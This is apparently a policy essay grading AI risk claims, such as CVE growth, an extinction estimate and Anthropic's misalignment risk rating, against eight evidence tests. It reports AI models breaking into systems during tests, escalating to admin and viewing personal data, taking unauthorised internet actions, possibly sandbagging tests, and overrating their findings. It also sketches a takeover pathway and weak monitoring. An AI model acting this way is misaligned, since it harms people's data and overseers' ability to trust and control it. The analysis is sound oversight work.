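It isn't always clear which statements go against a speaker's interests. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction could frighten Anthropic's customers, or it could persuade investors that the company is building something extraordinary. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet. That concession is easier to classify as against the company's interests, because a company that sells itself on safety gains little from it. OpenAI similarly gains little from disclosing that Astra's written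 reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Actions that require a sacrifice deserve more weight than words. Coxon gave up his job. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that Anthropic told investors it had limited the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, possibly at the expense of near-term revenue. But a dramatic restriction is also good publicity, and outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue the company lost.

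### Anthropic's warning to investors

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on 26 October, is the source of the much-quoted phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy, so a lawyer shouldn't present the warning as something the agency has checked.

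Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times Meta's 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, so length is a poor measure of how much danger a company sees. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, says companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

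The filing's wording is more cautious than the headlines suggest. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic wrote that people "within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk. The company thereby acknowledges these concerns without endorsing them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down to sound like a normal business. Mills, by contrast, calls the risk factors the wildest in the history of such offerings. Both descriptions are fair, because the language is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what Hubinger had written seven weeks earlier. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes him as saying that he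 and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

The State of AI argues that a prospectus deserves more weight than a blog post because the company can be sued over it, but this reasoning applies to only some of the statements in a prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits one that the law required. A company can therefore be sued for leaving out a danger but is unlikely to be sued for listing one that never happens, which encourages companies to list many.

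Specific factual claims are different because a false one could be expensive. Mills reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then changed settings and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The threat of a lawsuit makes that reassurance more credible than it would be in a press release. But its reliability still depends on how well Anthropic searched for such evidence, so a regulator should ask what the company examined.

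Some risk warnings also work as advertisements. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's concern that its models "write a large and growing share of our code", including for safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. An investor might read the models' growing share of the coding as good news. A regulator would find more use in the passage where Anthropic doubts that any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers have their own money at stake, and a regulator can ask them how much cover they offered and at what price.

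IBTimes UK describes behaviour resembling blackmail as something Anthropic expects only from advanced future systems, but Mills reports that the company said AI models, including its own, have already shown it. The difference has legal consequences because at least one federal appeals court has let investors sue companies that described something as a mere possibility when it had already happened. A lawyer should therefore quote the filing itself rather than a press summary.

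Despite the warnings, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer by the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations to them, according to NDTV Profit. Mowshowitz points out that the company's shares and bonds perform identically if AI kills everyone. An investor has no financial reason to pay less for a share because of the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to enjoy the money saved. The strong demand therefore doesn't show that investors had looked into the danger and found it small. Share prices could reflect smaller disasters, such as a lawsuit over a cyberattack, but they are almost useless for forecasting extinction.

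### How inflated claims might affect regulators

Developers and their critics may have reasons to exaggerate, and the most common worry is that this uses up regulators' attention. Legislators and agencies have limited time and staff, so a committee that spends a month on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software. A related worry is that new laws will cover disasters in the 2030s and leave out harms that people suffer now. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis.

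Inflated claims might also favour large companies. If fear of catastrophe leads to rules that cost every developer $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue will pay 0.02 percent of it, while a company with $10 million will pay 20 percent. Inflated claims might also convince officials that disaster is inevitable, so that they stop trying to prevent it. And false alarms could discredit later warnings that are true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discusses the last two problems in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and recalls that some of the least sensible voices rose to prominence in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. Amodei has an interest in setting his own warnings apart from theirs, but he may still be right about them.

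*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that alarm could instead increase attention to every kind of AI harm. A legislator who starts reading about AI out of concern about extinction may also learn about deepfakes, and some measures, such as a duty to report incidents, help with both.

Suppose a committee has ten hearing days a year for AI. If it spends three of them on extinction risk, seven remain for other AI issues. But if alarm about extinction also persuades the committee's leaders to raise the total to 15 days, 12 remain, which is more than the original ten. The distraction hypothesis assumes that the total is fixed, or at least grows too slowly to replace the days spent on extinction risk. That might be true of an agency with a fixed budget but not of a legislature that can choose its own agenda.

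### What the opinion experiments found

The best test so far measured the public's attention. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then asked them how worried they were about different risks.

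Participants who saw headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw. If people had a fixed amount of attention to divide between the two, worry about present harms should have fallen as worry about catastrophe rose.

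This null result is some evidence against a large distraction effect on the day of reading, because the experiments would very likely have detected one. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the experiments and the three kinds of headline, about 1,200 people saw each kind in each experiment. With groups of that size, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly a ninth of a standard deviation, which is small.

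The LessWrong post adds that Hoes announced the paper by contrasting present threats with "sci-fi doom", so any bias the researchers had probably favored the opposite result. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* reduce alertness to present ones. That qualifier matters because the experiments leave open whether it happens in some settings. The three experiments support one another, but the same team ran them all with the same method, so an independent replication would add more than a fourth experiment from Zurich. A replication would be especially useful now, because people who have read about the Hugging Face attack may react differently to a headline about rogue AI.

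Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and found that people became more concerned when the messages described harms close to their own lives, such as job loss, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own experience. If they are right, warnings of extinction would do little to distract the public from other harms. This would also count against the more optimistic theory that such warnings raise concern about those harms.

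Neither study can show how officials respond. A survey participant can worry about two risks at once, but an agency that assigns its only two AI engineers to catastrophic risk has none left for anything else. The participants in Zurich's experiments read a few headlines, while legislators hear from lobbyists, constituents and party leaders for months. An official who is very worried about biased software may still drop a bill on it because another bill gets more coverage. Researchers would have to study hearings, budgets, staff time and votes to learn how officials respond in practice.

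### What legislators took up

State legislatures provide some evidence of that kind. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

Most of the laws given as examples deal with harms already happening. More than half the states ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require disclaimers on it, and nearly all prohibit sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, and Tennessee protects performers from imitations of their voices. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes when someone notifies them. By then, extinction warnings had been in the news for two years and had not stopped legislators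 from acting on other harms.

But the count doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis. Curl and Rozenshtein don't sort the 1,200 bills by type of harm, and they count a bill that renames a task force the same as one that regulates an industry. Nobody knows how many laws on present harms the states would have passed if no one had raised the risk of extinction. The more optimistic theory predicts the near doubling of bills, but it would also have happened if legislators were responding only to the number of people who now use chatbots.

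Curl and Rozenshtein's account suggests other reasons why laws on present harms can be weak. Federal courts blocked deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could restrict parody and satire. Colorado's law on discrimination by AI was delayed until at least June 2026, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill. Fairness is also hard to legislate because researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of it, many of them incompatible. An official who blamed these setbacks on talk of superintelligence would need evidence that such talk contributed to them.

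*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for a May 2025 hearing, contrasts the "concrete, common" risks of software that scores tenants, patients or defendants with the risks of the most advanced models. It describes the second kind as "speculative and remote" for now, but possibly catastrophic or even existential. The committee's staff then ask how legislators should weigh the two.

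This framing was sensible because it separates how well established a risk is from how bad it could be. California went on to act on both kinds of risk, passing SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, and issuing rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems. One state's record can't establish a general rule, but it shows that a legislature can address catastrophic risk without abandoning other risks. SB 53 also gives little reason to fear that such laws crush small companies, because it applies only to developers of models above a very high threshold of computing power and places its heaviest duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

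The strongest evidence of a shift comes from Congress. The three main federal proposals of December 2026 all address dangerous advanced models, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act addressed an everyday abuse. Legislators may have been distracted by inflated claims, or they may have been responding to new evidence, as they should. AI agents had broken into a company's systems in July, and part of what California's staff called speculative had happened by then.

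The committee's paper also contains the clearest examples of inflated claims misleading officials, both of them reassuring claims about simple predictive software. In 2022, Toronto used a tool to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer claimed 90 percent accuracy, but on 64 percent of the unsafe days the beaches stayed open because the tool wrongly predicted safe water. Officials never overrode it. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis-prediction tool that had done well in internal tests, but a later study found that it missed two thirds of cases. In both examples someone eventually compared the claim with what happened, which is much harder to do with a claim about superintelligence.

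### September 2026

The events after Coxon's resignation show how hard it is to trace a warning's effect. He resigned on Tuesday 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, of "gambling with our lives". He called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He also denied that his post was a marketing stunt. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, his posts reached 100 million people.

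Hubinger publicly agreed with him and gave the estimate of more than 10 percent. The estimate's credibility is a separate matter from its effect. City AM reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, said, speaking only for himself, that developers think their work could wipe out humanity. Marks partly blamed commercial pressure for their decision to carry on. Anthropic responded by promoting its safeguards as the strongest.

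That weekend, Amodei published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and slower AI development in both the United States and China. GZERO Media reports that Altman and Musk quickly supported the proposal and that President Trump immediately rejected it, saying it could hand America's lead to China. In a post about AI, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and claimed there was a conspiracy against the technology and its data centres.

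Some voluntary commitments followed. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR and three other organisations. The agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Neither company has committed to slowing its development alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the share-offering documents that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but slow its development only if the whole industry does.

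The resignation was followed by an essay, a presidential rebuke and a new kind of oversight, but this order shows only that the earlier events could have led to the later ones. Other things were happening at the same time. Investigators had published their findings on the Hugging Face attack in August, OpenAI had launched Astra and proclaimed the "AGI era" in September, and two of the companies were preparing to sell shares.

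| What followed | How the warnings might have caused it | Another explanation | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | He had to answer criticism from his own staff | He had been working on it since the July attack | Dated drafts |
| Support from Altman and Musk | Silence would have looked reckless | A slowdown that binds everyone suits firms short of data centres | Whether they accept limits that cost them more than their rivals |
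| Trump's rejection | He was answering the proposal | He already opposed rules that might slow American developers | Any change in what his officials were planning before 8 September |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Public pressure made it costly to refuse | The companies were already negotiating after the July attack | The date when talks began |
| Existential-risk language in Anthropic's share offering | The company could no longer leave it out | It had discussed such risks for years, and securities law rewards long lists | Earlier drafts of the document |

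The last row is the easiest to assess. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) described the planned wording on 29 September, three weeks after the resignation. Companies usually spend months on an IPO filing, so Coxon's post probably didn't prompt the warning, though it may have changed a sentence or two.

President Trump, who has more power over American AI policy than any other official, rejected the proposal within days. His reaction is evidence against the simplest fear about extinction claims, that officials will neglect everything else to deal with them. But Trump would probably have opposed a slowdown whoever suggested it, so his reaction doesn't show that the warnings backfired. It also doesn't show that the administration ignores all AI risks, since the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models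 in June.

The episode may also have made warnings about AI less credible, and officials will be able to check one of the forecasts soon. According to the Associated Press, Amodei said in September that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents in taking over the whole internet within a year, perhaps within six months. If no system is close to that by September 2027, officials will have a reason to discount his next forecast. They can't test Hubinger's ten-year estimate this way until 2036. Discredited warnings tend to make people doubt later ones, and GZERO Media already cites old scares about printing, radio and television as a reason for doubt. That argument is weak here because the people who feared radio had no connection with the engineers who now build AI, and the technologies have little in common.

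None of the accounts of September measures whether regulators neglected other harms. A researcher could find out by counting the hearings, investigations and staff hours devoted to matters such as biased software and deepfakes before and after 8 September. The count would need a comparison group, because hearings might have fallen anyway. Suppose a legislature that took up extinction cut its hearings on present harms from ten to eight, while similar legislatures that ignored extinction cut theirs from ten to seven over the same months. The first legislature would have held slightly more hearings than expected, so its cut would not be evidence of distraction. An agency could start keeping such records now, with little effort, by noting which harm each hearing and investigation concerns and what prompted it.

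## Telling credible claims from speculative ones

Someone with strong reasons to exaggerate can still be right, so an official has to assess the claim as well as the speaker. Eight tests cover most of what matters in assessing a claim.

1. **The claim is specific.** It identifies the system, the harm and the date, so that everyone weighs evidence about the same thing.
2. **The speaker states every step.** Listeners fill a gap in the pathway with whatever they already believe.
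3. **Each step has evidence that others can check.** Anthropic wrote in a post on testing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as reported by Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. An eval is a test of a model, and outsiders can't judge one that they can't see or repeat.
4. **The speaker gives the marginal risk.** Otherwise AI takes the blame for harm that would have happened anyway.
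5. **The speaker gives the uncertainty.** "About 5 percent" might mean 4 to 6 percent or 0.1 to 40. If a law applies above 1 percent, the narrow range clearly meets the threshold and the wide one may not.
6. **Some observation could show the claim wrong.** If every possible result fits the claim, no result supports it.
7. **People without a stake have examined it.** They will look for mistakes that the speaker would rather not find.
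8. **The speaker's earlier claims have held up.** This matters most when outsiders can't check the evidence and have to take somebody's word for it.

An official can't grade a claim that isn't specific, and should send it back to the speaker. A claim should get the lowest grade, whatever its other strengths, if no observation could count against it. It should also get the lowest grade if any step leading to the harm is missing or lacks checkable evidence, because the harm happens only if every step does.

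The other failures usually only lower confidence in a claim. A missing baseline disqualifies a claim only if it says that AI has made something worse. A speaker with a financial interest and a poor record can still publish a test that anyone can repeat, and the result of repeating it matters more than the speaker's record.

The tests lead to three grades:

- **Supported:** others have checked the evidence for every step, and the remaining doubts are too small to change the conclusion.
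- **Partly supported:** every step has some evidence that others can check, but for at least one step it is thin, indirect or disputed.
- **Speculative but not excluded:** at least one step has no such evidence, and nothing rules the claim out.

If good evidence contradicts a claim, the claim is wrong, so it gets none of these grades. One example is the claim of 90 percent accuracy for Toronto's beach-safety tool.

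The grades describe the evidence, so a speculative claim may well be true. In February 2026 FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast that about 59,000 software flaws would be published that year. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reported that FIRST also called totals of 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible". Anyone who flatly predicted 100,000 then was speculating. In June, FIRST still expected only about 66,000, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported. The count passed 100,000 in November, so the same prediction would have gone from speculative to supported in nine months.

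Grades can also fall, because a reassuring trial such as RAND's goes out of date when newer models appear. An official should therefore date every grade and note which new result would change it.

### Software flaws: discovery and damage

One such claim is that AI has greatly increased the discovery of exploitable software flaws. Reported flaws usually get a number in a public catalogue called CVE. By mid-November 2026, the catalogue had gained more than 100,000 entries since January, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), which relies on a count by the security firm VulnCheck. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a second count of 97,664, against 48,150 in all of 2025. The two counts differ by less than 3 percent, too little to affect the conclusion that entries more than doubled.

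It is harder to show that AI caused the increase. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told reporters that AI research accounts for most of it. But Help Net Security points out that VulnCheck and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had also expanded their cataloguing and added old records. FIRST's forecast of 59,000 isn't a clean baseline either, because its range already allowed for new technology.

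Comparisons within one product are more convincing, since a change in cataloguing can't explain them. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in the summer of 2026, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Oracle's July updates went from 309 fixes to 1,449. These figures come from Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). In it, Chrome's head of engineering credits better AI models and Google's investment in using them. Nobody has worked out AI's exact share of the increase, but it is clearly large.

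A claim that flaws are exploitable needs its own evidence, because attackers can't use every flaw in the catalogue. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found that half of the flaws whose discovery they attributed to AI would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. The researchers think this is largely because people point AI agents at the most sensitive software. If they are right, the higher share doesn't show that AI is better than people at finding serious flaws.

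Anthropic's public ledger shows how far a reported find can be from a repaired flaw. The ledger belongs to Project Glasswing, through which the company lets selected organisations search for flaws with its Mythos model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the position on 2 November:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings that Anthropic counts | 37,966 |
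| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those: reported to the software's maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a staggering failure. The 217 fixes are about 0.6 percent of all the findings but 4 percent of those reported to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checks the figures against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws with a published fix, including cases where the maintainers never answered the report. That would be about 12 percent of the reported flaws. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find with Mythos in their own software and fix privately.

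A low repair rate mostly reflects a shortage of people to check reports and write fixes, so it is poor evidence that the flaws are imaginary. Reviews of the findings are more direct evidence. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of the 6,376 findings reviewed by outside firms are genuine, but those are only about a sixth of the total. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, with nine still undecided. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of its findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent.

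None of this weakens the general claim much, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's CVE entries, about 0.5 percent. But it does show how hard it is to find examiners without a stake, since VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Cornelißen runs a small AI service that looks for them.

Finding more flaws does not by itself show that damage has increased. Clubic reports that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of flaws and that this share is stable. At a stable share, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws. Google's researchers put the share at 0.23 percent because they count only the attacks they have observed, but they also saw an increase. They recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds.

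The answer also depended on when people looked. In late July, The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) concluded that the feared wave of attacks had not happened. VulnCheck had logged 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, up only 10 percent on the previous six months, while published flaws were up 45 percent. By mid-November, VulnCheck's total for the year was 1,363. If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, it added 868 in four and a half months, more than double the earlier monthly pace. The July article had warned that evidence of exploitation often surfaces late.

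However, attackers may not be using the flaws that AI found. In the July data, they had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for other flaws. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn published flaws into working attacks more quickly. When a company finds a flaw in its own product and fixes it before anyone else notices, finding it prevents damage. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws.

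The claim about discovery is supported, but the claim that these discoveries have greatly increased damage is speculative for now, because a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure losses. One flaw might expose an unused server, while another might let an intruder control a supermarket's refrigeration.

### A chance of more than 10 percent that AI kills everyone

Evan Hubinger gave no derivation for his estimate, so an official who wants to be fair has to construct the best argument for it, which has roughly four steps.

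One claim is that developers will build AI far more capable than people within ten years. According to Mowshowitz, METR's study of Anthropic attributed most of the recent acceleration there to AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. AI that helps build its successors could therefore reach that level well before 2036.

Developers then fail to give this AI the aims they intended, and don't notice. They already have trouble with weaker models. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026), the company has also warned that models may recognise tests more often than researchers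 believe and may deliberately underperform in them.

The companies use the AI anyway because they are racing one another. Gulf News reports that in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate the industry.

In the final step of the scenario, the AI kills everyone. Stuart Russell suggests that if people were obstructing an AI's goals, it could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or start a nuclear war by hacking into early-warning systems. He adds that people may be unable to predict the method, just as chimpanzees couldn't list the ways humans might wipe them out.

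If someone gives each of the first three steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the last step needs only about a 20 percent chance for the overall probability to reach 10 percent. Those inputs are not absurd, so the estimate is worth considering.

The strongest objection is to the last step. GZERO Media notes that Jacob Coxon, when pressed for details, mentioned a new virus and attacks on critical infrastructure. Either could be a terrible disaster and still leave billions of people alive. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to reach people on remote islands and in submarines, and overcome everyone trying to stop it. If the last step has a 2 percent chance instead of 20, the total falls to 1 percent.

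Russell's point about chimpanzees is a fair reply to anyone who says extinction is impossible because nobody can describe it in detail. But explaining why the evidence is missing doesn't replace it, and an official still has no way to tell whether the probability of extinction is 2 percent or 20 percent.

Another objection concerns the way AI fails. Researchers at Anthropic found that models' mistakes become less consistent on harder tasks. They predicted that AI would sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, which a takeover would seem to require. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) accepts the measurements but objects that they need tasks with known right answers, so they reveal little about how a system behaves in open-ended work. The finding is a reason for only limited doubt about the second step.

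The argument also assumes that people will carry on regardless. Hussein Abbass told AFP that the situation is still controllable, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and resumed under tighter controls. The pause was short, but it shows that a leading company can stop training.

Waiting until 2036 would hardly test the estimate. Suppose an official thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. The chance of surviving the decade would be 90 percent in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second. If humanity survives to 2036, the official's confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Predictions about the early steps would be much more useful, such as whether developers can find a hidden aim that other researchers have planted in a model.

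The grade is speculative but not excluded, because the last step has no evidence that others can check. Hubinger avoided inflating the claim by presenting the figure as a personal belief, but a news report or lawyer's brief that presented it as a finding would inflate it. A confident claim that the risk is below one in 10,000 gets the same grade, because it would need evidence that at least one of the steps almost certainly won't happen, and nobody has that evidence.

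### Anthropic's "low" rating

A developer needs a long argument to show that the risk of catastrophe from its own misaligned models is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If it has, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

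This is a good way to present a risk claim, because a critic can challenge each part separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

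Anthropic and METR reached similar conclusions for different reasons, and those reasons affect whether the low risk rating will hold for later models. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, the rating may also hold for the next model. But each gain in capability undermines a rating that depends on the models being too weak, and METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. The rating covers the models that existed on 15 July 2026, so it is already a weak guide to newer ones.

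METR's doubt about the methods is just as important, because an official can learn almost nothing from tests that would report "low" whether or not that was true. METR's agreement therefore adds support mainly through its own judgement about capability, and adds little for someone who distrusts that judgement.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

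In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated the risk very low in February 2026, but raised the rating to low in August. Its ratings would be harder to believe if they had never changed as its models improved.

The four break-ins during hacking tests, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), are less reassuring. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the evaluation partner's setup had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases. It discovered the fourth in August, while assembling records for METR. That case dated from January, so Anthropic did not know about this relevant incident when it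 issued its "very low" rating in February.

Anthropic then ran a much larger search of about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious. But one Claude model was checking the records of others, so an outside team should review a sample by hand.

The company's explanation of the incidents changed as well. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later dropped that position, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. By the end of August, it was describing both a security failure and alignment problems. Misconfiguration also can't explain a separate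 case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access.

The claim is partly supported for the models of July 2026. An outside reviewer has examined some evidence for each part of it, but the evidence on hidden misalignment is thin. The claim is speculative for later models until someone assesses them.

### The results compared

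| Test | AI has greatly increased the discovery of flaws | AI has over a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | The risk from Anthropic's misaligned models is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Yes, if "exploitable" has a definition | Harm and date are clear, the system isn't | Yes, for the models of 15 July 2026 |
| Every step stated | Yes | Not by Hubinger, though others have suggested steps | Yes, in eight numbered claims |
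| Checkable evidence for each step | Yes | For parts of the early steps only | Some for each, but thin on hidden misalignment |
| Marginal risk | Roughly, by comparison with 2025 | Yes, since the risk would be zero without AI | Yes, since the rating covers only risk from its own models |
| Uncertainty | Small for the totals, unknown for AI's share | A minimum with no upper limit | A word instead of a number, with a list of limitations |
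| Could be shown wrong | Yes, by new counts or by audits of who found what | Hardly, even in 2036 | In principle, but the methods might miss a higher risk |
| Examined by people without a stake | Partly; many of the examiners sell security services | Forecasters have studied the question, but not Hubinger's reasoning | Yes, in a light review that Anthropic could have vetoed |
| Earlier claims held up | Mixed; Claude overrated the severity of its finds | No known record on comparable forecasts | Mixed; Anthropic had missed an incident |
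| **Grade** | **Supported** | **Speculative but not excluded** | **Partly supported** |

An official shouldn't judge a claim by counting the tests it passes. The extinction estimate does fairly well on two or three tests, but a pathway with no evidence for its last step stays speculative however well it does on the others. The claim about software flaws does poorly on independence and track record, but that matters less because anyone can look up the CVE entries.

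The grades also don't rank the claims by importance. If the extinction estimate were right, it would matter far more than the number of flaws in Chrome.

### How the tests can fail

A speaker can pass most of the tests by weakening the claim. "AI may contribute to some cyberattacks" is easy to support, but it gives a regulator no reason to take any particular action. An official should grade the version of the claim that the proposed measure depends on. If a company uses its "low" rating to argue against new rules for next year's models, the official should grade its claim about next year's models.

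Harms that are easy to count also do better on these tests. The claim about software flaws did well partly because flaws get ID numbers and several organisations keep totals. Even those totals are incomplete. Google's researchers note that cloud providers often repair flaws found by AI without requesting a CVE number, and Help Net Security describes throwaway programs, written by AI on demand, whose flaws never reach any database. Nobody catalogues harms such as the gradual loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI, so a claim about such a harm could get a low grade for years because nobody has funded a way to measure it. When a claim fails for that reason, the official should record that nobody has looked for the evidence.

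A careful measurement can also make people trust a conclusion it doesn't support. In criticizing the study of scattered mistakes, Kinne argues that reviewers at a machine-learning conference check the mathematics but aren't there to check what the result means for people who govern AI. An official using the tests will catch this problem only if they ask what each piece of evidence measures and which step it belongs to.

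The most serious weakness of this grading is that it may come too late for sudden harms. When a harm builds up over years, officials can watch the grade change as evidence accumulates. For a sudden catastrophe, the first good evidence for the last step may be the catastrophe itself. The extinction claim will never be graded "supported", because nobody would be alive to grade it once the last step had happened. An official who acts only on claims graded "supported" has in effect decided never to act on that one, however strong the evidence for the earlier steps becomes.

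Developers try to deal with this by setting early warning thresholds, which are meant to leave time to respond, but these warnings can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this 16 weeks later, on 5 November. At twice the earlier pace of progress, those 16 weeks would have brought roughly as much improvement as 32 weeks did before.

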